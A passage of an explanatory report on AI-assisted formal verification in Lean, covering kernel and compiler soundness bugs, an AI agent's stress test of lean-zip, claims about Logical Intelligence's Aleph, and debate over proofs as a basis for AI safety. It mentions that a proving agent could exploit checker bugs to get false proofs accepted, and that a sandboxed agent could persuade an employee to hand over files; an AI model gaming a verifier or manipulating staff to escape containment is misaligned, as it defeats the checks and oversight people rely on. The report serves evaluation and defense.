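The bug fixed on 28 July was more serious. Ramana Kumar had used AI to help produce a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, always leads to 1. Kumar's proof had no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* excerpts an explanation by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect. The kernel failed to check a parameter that a data type didn't use, and a malformed value there could lead to a contradiction. The developers published a fix an hour after receiving a report.

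Kumar's proof also passed a week-old version of NanoDa, the independent checker used by lean-eval. NanoDa checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but a different bug made it accept the malformed value. NanoDa's developers had already fixed that bug, so the current version would have rejected the proof. Another checker, Lean4Lean, shared the kernel's bug because its developers had copied that part of the design.

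Adding a second checker helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to the first's. Suppose two checkers each accept one in 1,000 false proofs. If their mistakes are independent, only about one in a million would pass both. If both make all the same mistakes, the second checker doesn't help. The calculation also assumes that nobody is targeting both checkers at once, as Kumar's proof did. The Lean release notes recommend upgrading NanoDa as well as Lean for this reason.

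The compiler bug involved extracting part of a text from a position far beyond its end. Lean's definition gives an empty result, but the compiled code returned the whole text. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits combined the two results to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, then derived Fermat's Last Theorem from this contradiction in a few lines. `#print axioms` exposed the trick by listing an axiom for `native_decide`.

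The checkers are improving. By late November, 15 of the 36 entries in the Lean Kernel Arena, including Lean's own kernel and NanoDa, rejected all 97 invalid test proofs. The tests can include only known tricks, so proving theorems about the checker itself is a stronger approach. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports progress on this, and the work exposed an earlier kernel bug.

There is no sign that any of Aleph's proofs relied on these bugs, and an ordinary proof is very unlikely to trigger the ones from July by accident. But AI helped people find both July bugs and the one in the compiler. A proving agent that searches for anything Lean will accept could also find such a bug, so customers should run several up-to-date checkers on its output.

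### Compilers, runtimes and hardware

An experiment on data compression tested how well verified code withstands attack. In early 2026, ten AI agents built lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original data.

That theorem alone is a weak specification, because a program that left its input unchanged would also satisfy it. But lean-zip also has proofs about the compression format, and according to slides from Lean FRO (2026), the converted library passed its test suite.

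kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip with a Claude agent. The author first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified. The agent then ran the program more than 105 million times on unusual inputs, and found no memory errors in the verified code.

It did find two bugs elsewhere. The part of lean-zip that reads archive files had no theorems, and it used the file size written in an archive's header without checking it. A 156-byte file could list a size of several exabytes, and the program would crash trying to reserve that much memory.

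The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the code that every compiled Lean program relies on while it runs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24. But the sum wraps around at 2⁶⁴, so if *n* was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime reserved only 23 bytes, and the program could write far past the end of that space. The theorems about lean-zip assume the runtime works, so they could not rule out this bug.

On the whole, this is a good result for verification, because both bugs were outside the verified code. It also supports the claim of "a practical reality" better than Aleph's benchmark scores do, since AI agents produced a useful program along with proofs about it. But they did so more than two months before Logical Intelligence's announcement, and Lean FRO credits the work to a general-purpose AI.

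Proofs can also cover more of the lower layers. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents wrote over three million lines of Lean proof about the messaging app Signal. The proofs verify Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions, so engineers no longer have to trust the compiler that produced those instructions. Fonseca describes a wider trend, including work by Anthropic and the company Theorem on software for RISC-V processors. In the past, engineers usually verified only a small core of a program or a simplified model of it.

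Even a proof about machine instructions assumes that the processor carries them out as its manual describes. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor turned out to give slightly wrong answers to some divisions, and a correct proof about a program would not have prevented that. Engineers can also verify a chip's design, but a proof about the design can't rule out manufacturing defects in individual chips.

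### ArkLib, the pilots and the beta

ArkLib, a Lean library of cryptographic protocols and proofs about their security, is Logical Intelligence's main public example of Aleph in use. Lean FRO's *ArkLib* explains that Ethereum needs the library because computers on the network will check a short proof that transactions are valid instead of running every transaction again. A mistake in the protocol or the code could let an attacker forge a proof that invalid transactions are valid.

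Logical Intelligence says that by June Aleph had contributed 27 sets of changes and more than 12,000 lines of proof to ArkLib. The company lists this work under the heading "Trusted in Production", which is misleading because ArkLib mainly supplies specifications that engineers can use to verify production code. As Lean FRO notes, many of the production systems are written in Rust and need to be translated before engineers can verify them. Hicks (2026), who leads the Ethereum Foundation team overseeing the project, describes it as work to verify critical parts before they are deployed on Ethereum's main network.

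The Ethereum Foundation describes its efforts to verify this cryptography in *Formal Verification and the $20M zkEVM Initiative*, and Hicks reports that many teams have worked on the project for more than a year. Klaus and colleagues confirm that Aleph proved two theorems for their part of the project, in a code repository separate from ArkLib. They don't assess the larger contribution that Logical Intelligence reports.

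There is no comparable confirmation from business customers. In its May press release, Logical Intelligence mentioned "a limited set of pilots" for verified code generation. By late October, it was describing Aleph as "already being deployed with partners across several industries", without naming any. The June product page quotes two mathematicians, but one is Michael Freedman, who works for the company, and the other praises Aleph for checking a proof from a 2016 paper.

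In the press release, the company also promised a beta version of Aleph "later this year". The June page had a waiting list, and the late October page didn't mention a beta. The company still has a few weeks to release it, but there is no public sign of a release so far.

Some competitors are easier to evaluate. Anyone can try Harmonic's *Aristotle*, and Harmonic publishes case studies that identify the code involved. In one, Aristotle produced a version of LibTomMath, a C library for arithmetic with large numbers, that was 31–38% faster and met the same specification. In another, it found bugs in a chip design by the company Tensordyne. These are Harmonic's own accounts.

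Harmonic also lets users describe a property in plain English and uses AI to translate it into a Lean theorem. Its example, "The response is never longer than the request", would have ruled out Heartbleed, a bug that leaked data from web servers. Harmonic's claim that a result "never rests on the AI being right" is true of the proof, but whether the theorem states the intended property depends on the AI translating the English correctly.

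### Can proofs make AI safe?

Some AI safety researchers hope to use formal verification for much more than ordinary software. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification.

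The strongest argument for this approach is that checking a proof doesn't require trusting whoever wrote it. A company could accept code from an AI it doesn't trust, as long as people have approved the specification and an independent checker has accepted the proof. Approving the specification can also be much less work than reviewing the code. The lean-zip theorem about recovering the original data is four lines long, although a reviewer also has to understand the definitions it uses.

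Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the most serious threats from AI involve the physical world. A proof applies only to a mathematical model. The world is too complicated, and our data about it too incomplete, for a model to support strong guarantees. Many harms also have no precise definition that a theorem could use.

Both sides have a point about sandboxes, which are meant to keep an AI agent's code away from the rest of a computer. Fonseca reports that Theorem has proved isolation properties for a sandbox built on a small teaching operating system. People can state precisely that code inside a sandbox can't read files outside it, without predicting anyone's behaviour. But the agent could still write an email that persuades an employee to send it the files. To rule that out, a specification would have to define manipulation, and the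 world model would have to predict how employees respond.

Since 2024, the supporters have been right about the cost of proofs. A general coding agent can now solve VeriSoftBench's 100-task subset for about a dollar per task, and the Signal proofs cover software that many people use. Lean FRO's *About* also lists Microsoft's use of Lean to verify production cryptography in its SymCrypt library. Fonseca attributes the change to frontier models' "superhuman ability to generate proofs" and expects people to stop reading source code and find other reasons to trust it.

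In October 2026 a new company called &Truth raised $70 million to check code and generate proofs. The company said the money came from leaders in AI safety and venture capital but didn't name them, according to *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* (Kim, 2026). Kim adds that a proof doesn't show that the requirements cover everything users need.

These achievements leave Dickson's main objection unanswered because they concern software whose correct behaviour people can define. A proof about Signal's cryptography can't stop someone from adding the wrong person to a group chat. Cheaper proofs strengthen the case for verifying compression, cryptography and access controls, including when AI writes the code. They help much less with an AI system that gives medical advice, because people would first have to agree on a formal definition of harmful advice.
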